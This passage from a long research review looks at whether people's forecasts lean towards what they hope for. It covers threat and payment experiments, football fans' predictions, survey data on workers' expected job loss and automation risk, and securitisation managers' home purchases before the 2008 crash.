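Other economists have also had trouble finding wishful thinking in experiments. Coutts (2019) gave people a stake in the answers to three tasks and found wishful thinking in only one. Barron (2021) found no difference in how strongly people responded to good and bad news about their chances of winning a prize.

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues popularized the claim that people discount bad news, based on studies of how people forecast misfortunes such as serious illness. Participants estimated their own risk, learned how common the misfortune was, and then estimated their risk again. They revised their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

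Shah and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022) dispute this. They argue that people who update rationally can produce the same pattern, because those who receive bad news differ from those who receive good news. For example, a woman might put her risk of a disease at 10% because she believes that the average is 20% and that her habits halve it. When she learns that the average is 30%, she correctly raises her estimate to 15%, which closes only five points of the 20-point gap between her first estimate and the average. A man with no special information might assume that he is average and say 40%. On hearing the same figure, he correctly drops to 30% and closes the whole gap. A researcher comparing the two could wrongly conclude that she resisted bad news while he welcomed good news.

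Burton and colleagues also found the asymmetry for neutral life events, where wishes should have no effect. Engelmann and colleagues add that Sharot's studies did not experimentally vary how much people wanted the outcome. The evidence on good and bad news therefore can't establish that people discount warnings about their own future, but it doesn't rule this out.

### Under threat of a shock or a loss

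Engelmann and colleagues noticed that most laboratory experiments had offered people prizes, while the puzzling cases outside the laboratory, such as patients avoiding medical tests, involved threats. They therefore ran five experiments with 1,714 people in which something unpleasant might happen.

In every experiment, participants saw a pattern on a screen and said which of two kinds it was, for instance whether its stripes tilted left or right. One kind carried a threat. In the first four experiments, its appearance meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds. Participants knew which kind was dangerous, and the researchers swapped it regularly so that a general tendency to see left-hand tilts could not distort the results. The answer did not affect the shock, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so participants did best by reporting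 what they saw.

A person who wants to believe that no shock is coming will tend to see the harmless pattern, which makes her more accurate when that pattern is on the screen and less accurate when the dangerous one is. Engelmann and colleagues measured this bias as the percentage-point difference between the two accuracy rates. An unbiased participant scores zero, and one who always reports the harmless pattern scores 100.

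| Experiment | People | What they had to identify | Threat | Bonus for accuracy | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Commoner colour among 100 dots | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |
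| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50 | £1 | About 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Failing to win £0.50 | £1 | About −5 |

Over the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their accuracy above chance by almost a third. The bias was larger when the pattern was harder to identify. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and between 2 and 3 points for the others, which was not statistically significant. This fits theories that people are more prone to wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous.

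In two of the experiments, Engelmann and colleagues included trials with no threat at all. Accuracy on these trials was between the rates for harmless and dangerous patterns, as expected if people were thinking wishfully. If fear had only spoiled their concentration, without biasing them in any direction, they should have done best when there was no threat. The bias also did not depend on a mistaken belief that answering "harmless" would prevent the loss, since the 81% of participants who correctly said that their answers made no difference were about as biased as the others.

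People also differed consistently in their bias. When Engelmann and colleagues split each person's trials into two halves, the bias in the two halves correlated at around 0.5. Most participants were biased towards the outcome they hoped for, but some were biased towards the one they feared, and people who said they usually expect the worst tended to show less wishful thinking. A group average can therefore hide individuals who err in opposite directions.

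The fifth experiment left out the one-in-three chance and presented the same expected payoff as either a loss or a gain. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time a certain pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and won 50 pence each time it appeared. Both groups could expect to leave with £8 after 32 trials. The group facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points towards the harmless pattern. The group that could win was about 5 points more accurate when the pattern meant no prize, a slight bias towards pessimism.

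Engelmann and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The group facing losses reported more anxiety and less excitement, and anxiety gives people something to escape from. The group hoping for gains could also hedge more easily, by reporting the pattern that brought no prize so that they would earn the accuracy bonus if they missed the prize. The pessimism was smaller and not statistically significant among self-described risk-takers, who have less reason to insure themselves.

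This would explain why economists who offered prizes so often found no bias, but not why Mayraz's Farmers and Bakers, who also stood to gain, were biased. The experiments with losses are a closer comparison for people whose jobs are under threat, and they suggest that such people would underestimate the danger. However, participants in those experiments were reporting a pattern they had just seen on a screen, which is not strictly forecasting. The pattern concerned the future only because it determined their risk.

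### Paying people to be right

Critics of the early card experiments objected that people might be stating hopes they didn't believe, since a wrong answer did them no harm. If so, paying people for accuracy should make the bias disappear. Payment should also shrink a sincere bias if people give up some accuracy for comfort, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, which implies that a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 and found no reduction, and the results were statistically incompatible with the predicted fall.

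In their first three experiments, Engelmann and colleagues made the larger bonus 20, 80 and 200 times the smaller one, respectively. The larger bonus did not significantly reduce the bias in any of them. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with the small bonus and 17.0 with the large one, even though wishful thinking reduced a participant's expected earnings by about £0.87 on trials with a dangerous pattern and a large bonus. That was roughly ten minutes' pay on the website used to recruit participants.

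With a larger bonus, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated more, but they were no more accurate. The stripes in the first two experiments appeared only briefly, for 150 milliseconds in the first, so thinking harder afterwards could not make the evidence clearer, and it left as much room for wishful thinking as before.

The dots of the fourth experiment stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so anyone who wanted the right answer could count them. Here the larger bonus did improve accuracy, by about 1.6 points. Over all 407 participants it still made no statistically significant difference to the bias. The effect appeared when Engelmann and colleagues separated people by whether they had counted:

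- Just over half never counted, and the larger bonus did not reduce their bias.
- Another 38% counted sometimes, and their bias fell significantly when the bonus was larger.
- The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time, which left little room for bias at either bonus.

Participants chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the size of the bonus varied within each group. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people believe what they like as far as the evidence allows, rather than weighing the drawbacks of a comforting belief against its benefits as the model assumes, and that money helps only if it leads them to get better evidence. An employee who could learn more by reading her company's accounts might forecast better if someone paid her for accuracy. If the decision about her job depends on a meeting she can't attend, the payment would probably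 change little.

In *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey offered more money for a single answer and recruited people with strong feelings about their teams. The participants were 770 American football fans, recruited in the second week of the 2010 season. About half predicted the winner of a game involving their favourite team, and the others predicted a game between two teams they were neutral about. A correct answer earned a gift certificate worth either $5 or $50. Among fans predicting their own team's game, 81% of those offered $5 and 76% of those offered $50 picked their team, a difference that could be due to chance.

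Many of these fans were right to expect a win because their team was stronger. Simmons and Massey therefore used the bookmakers' point spread, the expected margin of victory, to identify the stronger team in each game. Fans of the weaker team were much less likely than neutral fans to predict that the stronger team would win (odds ratio 4.91). If 80% of neutral fans had picked the stronger team, for instance, only about 45% of the weaker team's fans would have done so.

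Simmons and Massey also tried to identify which fans believed their own predictions. They counted a fan as a "true believer" only if the fan gave the predicted winner more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised if that team lost than if it won, and reported both being extremely motivated to be accurate and making a genuine prediction. The 313 people who met all four conditions were somewhat less biased than the full group, but their bias was still large. This suggests that some of the other fans picked their team without believing it would win, but that most of the optimism was sincere.

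The evidence has two weaknesses. Simmons and Massey asked for a yes-or-no prediction, the kind most open to wishful thinking, and asked for probabilities only afterwards, so fans may have chosen figures to match their picks. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to lifelong support of a football team, so fans of a weak team may have sincerely believed, for reasons other than hope, that it was better than the bookmakers thought. In another study, *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed fans through a season, paying them for accuracy and letting them see the results. The fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

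A few results suggest more strongly than others do that payment may reduce bias. Krizan and Windschitl describe an experiment in which participants judged the chance of a large move in the stock market, and some stood to win a lottery ticket if it happened. Participants' comments afterwards suggest that the promise of $20 for the most accurate person may have suppressed any bias. Armor and Sackett found that people were more optimistic about hypothetical events than real ones, so some optimism may disappear when answers have consequences. Zimmermann found that payment reduced self-serving memory errors. But when Krizan and Windschitl compared the card experiments, the odds ratio was 2.09 where researchers had encouraged accuracy with money or instructions and 2.31 where they had not. With only five samples in one group and seven in the other, that comparison could easily have missed a moderate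 effect.

Paying participants for accurate forecasts sometimes reduces the bias a little but seldom removes it. Wishful answers are therefore unlikely to be mostly insincere, at least in experiments where nobody was watching which side a participant took.

### Taking one side of a dispute

In bargaining experiments by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, which Mayraz describes, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. They tried to agree on a payment before the case reached a judge, and they also predicted how much the judge would award. They had a financial incentive to predict honestly. Even so, plaintiffs expected a significantly higher award than defendants did, and this disagreement led some pairs to miss a settlement that would have left both of them better off.

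Participants were assigned roles at random, so the plaintiffs had no prior reason to expect a generous judge. These experiments also resemble professional disputes more closely than card games do, because the evidence consisted of arguments that people could read selectively. But for that reason, Mayraz doubts that they demonstrate wishful thinking. While preparing to bargain, participants may have concentrated on the arguments for their own side, and later based their predictions on what they remembered best. A lawyer with no personal interest in the outcome might make the same error after preparing one side of a case.

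In Little and Nunnari's ballot experiments, people who learned their side before reading the evidence ended up further apart, which is consistent with Mayraz's explanation. If bias in forecasts about a profession's future comes from hope, it should affect anyone who would suffer from the event. If it comes from preparing a case, it should be strongest in people who spend their time defending the profession in public, such as the officers of its association, and weaker in colleagues who would lose just as much but never have to argue about it.

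### Small stakes and short waits

Participants in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues could lose at most £5 on a single trial, out of money the researchers had just given them. Someone who loses a career may lose most of her income for years. The experiments do not establish that a larger threat produces a larger bias. When the possible loss rose from 10 pence to £5, people reported more anxiety, with an average of 4.15 against 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their bias grew by less than three points, which was not statistically significant. Mayraz ran two sessions with half the usual stakes and found roughly half the bias, but had too few participants to tell whether the difference was real. These results therefore can't be used to reliably estimate how large the bias would be when someone's livelihood is at stake.

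The waits in these studies were also much shorter than a worker's may be. Participants in the shock experiments learned the outcome within eight seconds, and the football fans waited a few days. A worker may live with a threat for years, during which she can get used to it, look for reassurance or begin to brace for the worst. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether the length of the wait matters. They also suggest letting people pay to avert the bad outcome, since their participants, unlike many workers, could do nothing about it.

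The participants were mostly students and members of online panels. The shock experiment may have attracted unusually calm people because the invitation mentioned shocks, which Engelmann and colleagues offer as a possible reason why the bias there was so small. Apart from the football fans, hardly any participants had cared about the outcome for more than an hour or so. None had trained for ten years in a skill that the event would make worthless, or had colleagues and an employer who would hear the forecast.

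Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes are unlikely to predict the size of the bias in any particular application. The bias ranged from about 4 points to more than 16 even across their first four experiments, which all used the same basic procedure.

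## Workers' forecasts about losing their own jobs

Some large household surveys interview the same people every year, so economists can compare workers' forecasts of losing their jobs with what happened. On average, workers have overestimated the risk by a factor of about two. Surveys about automation give a different impression, because most people expect machines to reduce the number of jobs but far fewer expect to lose their own. Economists have checked the job-loss forecasts against tens of thousands of outcomes, but most of the automation forecasts can't be checked yet because they concern dates that are still years away.

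### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, used two national surveys. In Germany, working people rated their chance of losing their job within two years from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. In Australia, employees gave their percent chance of losing their job in the next 12 months. Dickerson and Green used later interviews to identify who had lost a job through dismissal, closure or the end of a temporary contract.

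Between 1999 and 2005, German workers put their chance of losing their jobs at 21.4% on average, and 9.7% lost them. Australian workers, surveyed between 2001 and 2007, put theirs at 10.1% on average, and 4.9% lost their jobs. Dickerson and Green cite earlier studies that found the same pessimism among British employees and older Canadian employees.

In Germany, 42% of workers put their risk of losing their job at zero, which was slightly too low, since 5.9% of them lost their jobs. The overestimates came from the other workers and were largest among those who gave a 100% chance, of whom only 42% lost their jobs. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

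The forecasts were still informative, since people who gave higher figures lost their jobs more often, even compared with others of the same age, education and type of contract. When a worker's own estimate rose from one survey to the next, her actual risk tended to rise too, but by much less than she thought. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), analysed more years of the Australian survey and found that each extra percentage point in a worker's forecast went with an actual risk only 0.10 to 0.18 points higher. On those figures, a worker who says 60% is only 5 to 9 points more likely to lose her job than a similar worker who says 10%.

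The surveys might have missed some of the losses that people foresaw. A worker who sees a dismissal coming can resign first, or be right about the dismissal but wrong about the year. Dickerson and Green checked both possibilities in the Australian data. Workers whose forecasts were ten points higher were only 0.4 points more likely to resign. Another 1.9% of workers lost their jobs in the second year, but they hadn't given high forecasts the year before.

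The Reserve Bank paper raises the possibility that frightened workers may have saved their jobs by working harder, which is more difficult to rule out. A worker might have been right to forecast a 20% chance of losing her job, and then reduced it to 10% by working harder.

### Alarm or trouble with percentages

Theories that people brace for bad news, or that missing a threat is worse than a false alarm, predict this kind of excessive alarm, but workers could also overestimate their risk without being afraid. Job loss is rare, so a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low. Suppose a hundred workers each face a 5% risk, and ninety of them say 5% while the other ten say 50% because they have no idea. The average forecast is then 9.5%, close to the Australian figure, even though none of them is especially worried.

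Real answers show signs of this. In both countries they cluster at 50% and 100%. The Australian interviewers also asked people for the chance that they would leave the job voluntarily. In 5.3% of cases the two chances added up to more than 100%, even though nobody can both resign and be dismissed from the same job. In 305 cases, people put both chances at 100%.

The Reserve Bank paper considers a related explanation called conservatism, a general tendency to overstate low probabilities and understate high ones. If conservatism fully explained the errors, the gap between forecast and reality should shrink for workers at high risk, but it grows. The paper also finds that individuals err in the same direction year after year, with most overestimating their risk and a minority underestimating it. Those who are too pessimistic about keeping their job are also slightly more likely to be too pessimistic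 about finding one. These patterns look more like temperament than a reaction to a particular threat.

The surveys include no forecasts of the same workers' job losses by people with nothing to lose, such as economists or workers in other firms. If these outsiders also estimated the risk at twice its actual level, the workers' stake would not be the cause. So the surveys show that workers on average overestimate their risk of losing their jobs, but not that the prospect of losing their wages makes them do so.

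### Hope about the next job

The same workers were too optimistic about finding an equally good job after a dismissal. In the Australian survey, respondents estimated the chance that, if they lost their job, the one they eventually found would be at least as good in wages and benefits. Dickerson and Green counted a new job as equally good if it paid at least 90% of the old weekly wage in the year after the loss. People who went on to lose their jobs had estimated this chance at about two-thirds on average, but just under half of them found an equally good job.

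German workers rated how hard it would be to find an equally good job by choosing one of three answers instead of giving a percentage. Among those who later lost their jobs, fewer than half of the people who had answered "easy" found an equally good one, while nearly one in five of those who had answered "almost impossible" did.

Careless answers can't easily explain this error. Answers of "fifty-fifty" would pull the average towards 50%, which was close to the true rate, yet the average was well above that. The question asks about a job that people would "eventually" find, so checking after one year might be too early, but Dickerson and Green report the same pattern over two years. The question's phrase "as good as" is also open to interpretation, and vague questions leave more room for optimistic answers.

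People who are already unemployed also tend to overestimate their chances of finding work. The Reserve Bank paper found this in Australia, and *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies that found it elsewhere. Australians who had been out of work longer were less hopeful on average, but this was because the more hopeful people had found jobs and left the group, not because people learned from rejection. When the Reserve Bank economists followed individuals, they found that those still searching were about as hopeful as before.

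Workers overestimated both their chance of losing a job and their chance of finding an equally good one, and these errors partly cancel. If all Australian workers were as hopeful about finding a new job as those who lost theirs, they would have put the chance of losing a job and not finding an equally good one at about a third of 10.1%, or 3.4%. The actual figure was slightly more than half of 4.9%, or about 2.5%. On that assumption, workers overestimated the chance of this outcome by roughly a third, although they overestimated the chance of losing a job by about a factor of two.

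### Recessions and the fears of 2026

The size of workers' errors also changes with the economy, and researchers disagree about how. According to the Reserve Bank paper, Australians' forecasts of job loss rose more than their estimated real risk in both the 2001 downturn and the global financial crisis. Du and colleagues found the reverse in the United States. They used the Survey of Consumer Expectations, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions about 1,300 households every month, and extended its results back to 1978 using an older survey. They also trained an algorithm to forecast job losses from some 600 economic indicators, using only the information available at the time.

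The algorithm's forecasts responded to worsening conditions faster than workers' forecasts did. Less educated workers, whose jobs are most at risk in a recession, changed their views most slowly. When the pandemic began, workers' estimates of their risk jumped, but actual job losses rose far more. Perceived and actual rates were similar in these American results, unlike in Germany and Australia, where the gap was large. However, the actual rate counted moves from work into unemployment rather than job losses, so it excluded people who went straight to another job and included some who resigned.

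Du and colleagues suggest that households are slow to take in economic news, and that some workers' actual risk changes less than others'. Neither explanation involves wishful thinking. But workers who underreact to worsening conditions can be too pessimistic in an ordinary year and too optimistic just before a recession.

Respondents to the New York Fed's October survey saw, on average, a 45.3% chance that national unemployment would be higher in a year, the highest since April 2020 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020*). They also thought themselves more likely to lose their own jobs than in September, though the likelihood was still relatively low (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*). In October, employers added 165,000 jobs and the unemployment rate fell to 4.1%.

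Quartz, a business news site, reported in June 2026 that expectations of unemployment had risen most among the best educated and highest paid, whereas for most of the survey's history poorer and less educated people had worried more, usually with good reason. Quartz argued that the new fear was out of proportion to actual layoffs, citing a 2025 analysis in which college graduates were nearly 12 percentage points more likely to have a job than people without a degree.

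This evidence doesn't show that higher earners are wrong, because it describes who had work in the past, while the survey is about national unemployment in the year ahead. A well-paid manager can also expect unemployment to rise without expecting to lose her own job. Higher earners were similarly worried in late 2008, when 74% of the top third by income expected unemployment to rise, against 59% of the bottom third. Unemployment rose sharply over the following year. The October 2026 forecasts can be checked in October 2027.

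### One's own job and everyone else's

Surveys about automation usually find that people worry more about workers in general than about themselves. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) uses a 2015 Pew Research Center poll of 2,001 American adults. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) analyses a December 2022 Pew poll that asked workers about the effects of AI over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans similar questions in March 2026.

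| Survey | Work in general | Own job |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (2015 survey) | 65% of adults thought that machines would definitely or probably do much of today's human work within 50 years | 18% of workers thought that their job would definitely or probably not exist in its current form in 50 years |
| Ford (2022 survey) | 71% of workers expected a major impact on workers generally | 40% expected a major impact on themselves |
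| Quinnipiac University (2026 survey) | 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities | 30% of employed people were concerned that AI would make their job obsolete |

Americans are increasingly worried both about jobs in general and about their own. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that 27% of workers worried about their own job becoming obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

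TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses* quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, who thinks people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine it hurting them. That may be so, but the 70% of Americans who expected fewer opportunities and the 70% of workers who were not concerned about their own job don't contradict each other. If AI eliminated 30% of jobs, the first group would be right and the second could be too.

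To show that people are inconsistent, a researcher would need to ask about their own jobs and other people's on the same scale. Suppose that a company's thousand employees give their own jobs, on average, a 20% chance of disappearing within ten years, but expect 40% of the company's jobs to disappear in that time. These averages can't both be right. The employees may still be right about themselves and wrong about the company, perhaps because they know their own work at first hand but have only a rough idea of other people's and read alarming headlines about it.

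A worker can overestimate her own risk of losing her job and still think she is safer than others. For example, she may put her own chance of dismissal at 10% when it is really 5%, and other people's at 20%. The patterns in the job-loss and automation surveys can therefore hold for the same person.

The two sets of surveys also concern very different events. "Will you lose your job in the next 12 months?" covers every cause of dismissal, and the worker may already have seen signs of trouble. Pew's 2015 question was about whether an occupation would survive for 50 years. A 30-year-old would be 80 by then and had no wages at stake, so her answer may have reflected pride in her work more than fear for her income. Workers under 30 were more confident than those over 50 that their occupation would survive (84% versus 76%).

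People are less confident when they consider their own employment over a shorter period. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 members of the US labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Among the top tenth of earners, those under 40 gave nearly 50%, while older ones gave less than 30%.

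White-collar workers now worry more than manual workers about being replaced by machines. In Pew's 2015 survey, 17% of people in manual jobs were concerned about this, against 5% of others. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, against 29% of manual and service workers. People usually worry more about society than about their own job, but those who worked mainly for status did the opposite. If people mainly responded to threats to their status by denying them, this group should have been among the least worried.

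### Whether experience and warnings change the forecast

Ford accepts that the gap between workers' estimates of their own risk and of others' risk can't be treated as bias, because nobody knows each worker's true risk. He therefore tested whether the gap depends on experience with AI. He reasons that people motivated to dismiss a threat should use what they learn about AI's failings, so heavy users should feel the most secure. He found the opposite. Light users who expected a major impact on workers generally were about 40 percentage points more likely to expect one on themselves than light users who didn't. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points.

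Several features of the data weaken this test. Pew ran the survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so few of the heavy users can have had much experience with chatbots. A "major impact" could be welcome. Ford adjusted for industry, education and income but not for occupation, and heavy users may have had jobs that AI was more likely to change.

Golin and Rauh told a random half of their participants the average risk for their occupation, taken from a 2020 survey of workers. They told some that the figure came from Oxford economists and others that it came from people like them. Participants who learned of a higher risk than they had estimated became more favourable to redistribution. A figure at least 50 points above their own estimate raised the average income tax rate they preferred by 4 points. These participants also said they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely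 to retrain or change occupation. Learning of a lower risk had little effect.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore bad news about their jobs. But the bad news was other workers' opinions, so the experiment can't show whose estimates were more accurate.

Telling people when AI might replace workers barely changed their forecasts of when machines would take over their own job or other people's. In a March 2024 experiment reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to read no date. Nearer dates did not worry participants more than distant ones. The three dated versions together slightly raised concern about unemployment, but only the 2060 version did so significantly by itself. The researchers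 suggested that readers found the later date more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Menon and Zhang call these beliefs stubborn. The participants could be in denial, but people who have already heard many predictions about AI can reasonably give little weight to one more. The earliest of the three dates has arrived, and US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, so participants who expected no mass job losses by then have been right so far. But the layoffs may not come in the same year as the technology.

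### Forecasts nobody can score yet

Most forecasts about automation can't be checked yet. Golin and Rauh's ten-year forecasts can be checked in about 2032, Pew's 2022 forecasts in 2042, and its 2015 forecasts in 2065. Many polls can never be scored, because they measure worry without a probability or a deadline. Wording matters even when researchers can check the outcome. When the German survey replaced phrases such as "probably not" with a numerical scale, the same people's answers predicted their job losses better.

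Some researchers use expert ratings in place of outcomes. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) compared British workers' expectations with expert measures of how exposed their jobs are to AI. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), some German tax advisers saw their own guesses next to expert estimates of how far machines could do the jobs in their field. But ratings of what machines could do don't show who lost a job, and the experts may be wrong too.

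The 35% that Golin and Rauh found can be roughly compared with past job losses. If each Australian worker had a 4.9% chance of losing a job every year, independently of earlier years, about 40% would lose at least one in ten years, for any reason. The true share would be lower, since some people lose jobs repeatedly. A 35% risk from automation alone would therefore mean far more job loss than in the recent past. The forecast looks high by that standard, but past rates are a poor guide when technology changes rapidly.

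A poll of 1,250 employed American adults gives an early, partial check on workers' forecasts. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% had lost a job to AI, while 6% had moved into roles that AI had created between 2023 and 2026. These figures depend on workers knowing why their employer dismissed them. They also leave out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still out of work, because the poll covered only people with jobs.

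## Professionals whose pay or career depends on the outcome

Professionals often overestimate the chance of an outcome that would benefit them. Researchers have found this among mortgage bankers, stock analysts, Google employees and campaign workers. Some believed their forecasts and others did not. But scientists at the oil company ExxonMobil, for example, projected global warming accurately, while its executives questioned such projections in public.

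The workers in the job-loss surveys had little reason to lie, because only researchers saw their answers. Professionals, by contrast, make forecasts that employers, clients or voters see, and that may earn them a bonus or protect their budget. To find out what professionals really believe, researchers therefore look for evidence that these pressures don't affect, such as what professionals did with their own money or wrote in an anonymous survey.

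### Mortgage bankers' own homes

In the early 2000s, US banks made large profits from securitisation, bundling thousands of loans and selling investors a claim on the repayments. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by 2011, and mortgage losses helped set off the 2008 financial crisis. Many people concluded that the bankers had seen the crash coming and kept selling for their bonuses. Some bankers had called their own products garbage in emails that came out in lawsuits.

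Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the homes that securitisation managers bought and sold for themselves to test whether they had expected a crash. A banker who expected one might still have sold mortgage securities at work, where other people would bear the loss, but she would have had no such reason to buy a second home and bear the loss herself. A home is also a large part of most families' wealth, so buyers have a strong incentive to think carefully about prices. Trades in an employer's shares are a worse guide to belief, because loyalty can influence them.

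Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 managers from the 1,760 people registered for the securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006. They deliberately included more from the firms most associated with the crisis and left out people who worked on credit cards, student loans and other non-mortgage debt. Most of the managers were vice presidents or managing directors, senior enough to price mortgage securities but below the top executives. The researchers used public records to find which homes each manager owned between 2000 and 2010.

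The two comparison groups also had 400 people each. One was made up of stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms, and their incomes also rose during the boom. The other was made up of lawyers who did not practise real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work. Neither group had inside knowledge of the mortgage business.

| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
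|---|---|---|---|
| Average income of home buyers, 2004–2006 | $339,000 | $418,000 | $174,000 |
| Change from 2000–2003 | +37% | +16% | +2% |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes bought and moves to dearer homes, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Return lost by trading homes, 2000–2010 | 3.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

The managers sold fewer homes than the analysts and lawyers and bought more, whereas if they had known a crash was coming, they should have sold more or at least bought fewer. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the managers bought 12 homes for every 100 homeowners in their group, against 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for how many people already had several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the 2005 difference from the analysts was statistically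 significant but the difference from the lawyers was not. So the managers were clearly no more cautious than people without special knowledge, but the evidence that they were more reckless is weaker.

The last row of the table compares each person's trades with simply keeping the homes they owned in 2000. All three groups would have done better by not trading. After adjusting for age, the managers lost 2.7 points more than the analysts. The true difference is probably larger, because the calculation assumes everyone also held a large amount of cash.

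The managers were also less cautious where the bubble was bigger. In 2004–2005, they made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts did in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York. In New York the difference was 5 to 6. The Southern California comparison includes only 52 people.

### Whether they could have known and bought anyway

The managers were earning more, and people buy houses to live in and to show off as well as to invest, so a manager might have bought a beach house even if she expected a crash. But if she had known that her bonuses would soon end, she should have bought something modest for her income. The average price managers paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income during the boom, much like the prices the other groups paid. When the crash came, the managers sold the homes they had bought in 2004–2006 faster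 than the others did, largely because those who lost their jobs sold their homes. They seem to have misjudged their own careers as well as house prices.

The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the purchase price throughout, as the other groups did, whereas a well-informed buyer might have borrowed nearly all of it and planned to default, leaving the risk to the bank. The managers were also no more likely than the analysts to buy in states where lenders find it hard to pursue a defaulter's other assets.

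Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against homebuilders' shares, though this would have been expensive and offset only part of the risk. In the dice experiment in Burkina Faso, people insured themselves by betting against the outcome they hoped for. A desire for insurance would make the main result stronger evidence, because the managers' salaries already depended on the housing market, and a manager who wanted insurance should have owned less property than a lawyer on the same income.

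The purchases suggest that the managers were sincerely optimistic about housing, though they don't show how confident the managers were. A manager who put the chance of a crash at 20% could still have bought. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans defaulted first, so they may have known that many of those loans were bad and still expected prices in their own neighbourhoods to hold. In a summary of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong write that if Wall Street was complicit in lowering lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider crash. The contemptuous emails are therefore compatible with the second-home purchases, since a banker could misrepresent the quality of a security while believing in the market as a whole.

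### Whether the job caused the error

People did not enter securitisation at random. Those who believed house prices would keep rising may have been more likely to join the business, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer over-optimistic staff because it takes less pay to motivate them. In either case, people would have been optimistic before they had a stake in the outcome.

The managers may also have relied on bad models. In a preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) point out that banks commonly based their valuations on historical house prices. Prices in different regions had moved largely independently, so the models treated simultaneous falls across the country as very unlikely. But easy credit had begun to push prices up in all regions together. An employee with nothing at stake who used the same models would also have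 underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall.

The draft also compared the securitisation managers with lawyers who specialised in real estate. Between 2004 and 2010, these lawyers did significantly better with their own homes than the managers did, and better than other lawyers. So at least some people with relevant knowledge were cautious, and the crash was not simply bad luck. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the real estate lawyers saw the market more clearly because they weren't parties to the deals. But these lawyers also lose work when the housing market collapses, so if a stake alone were enough to cause the error, they should have shown some of it.

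The published article leaves out this group, and some of the other results differ between versions. In the draft, the managers bought about as many homes as the analysts and more than the ordinary lawyers, and returns did not differ significantly. Neither version found evidence that the managers were cautious.

Comparisons within the industry fit the idea that the job mattered. The 161 managers who worked for issuers of mortgage securities lost 6 points more by trading their homes than the 239 who worked for investors. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis did worse, by a similar margin, than people at the best-performing firms. Bénabou's theory of groupthink predicts this, since denial should spread most easily where colleagues stand to lose together. But hiring could also explain it, because the firms that recruited the most optimistic people would have taken the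 biggest risks and failed worst.

Changing people's pay and observing their judgments would give better evidence of cause. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, which found that badly designed pay schemes can distort the judgment of commercial bank loan officers. This makes it plausible that the job contributed to the managers' optimism, but the study of their homes cannot show that it did.

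### Analysts whose banks wanted the client's business

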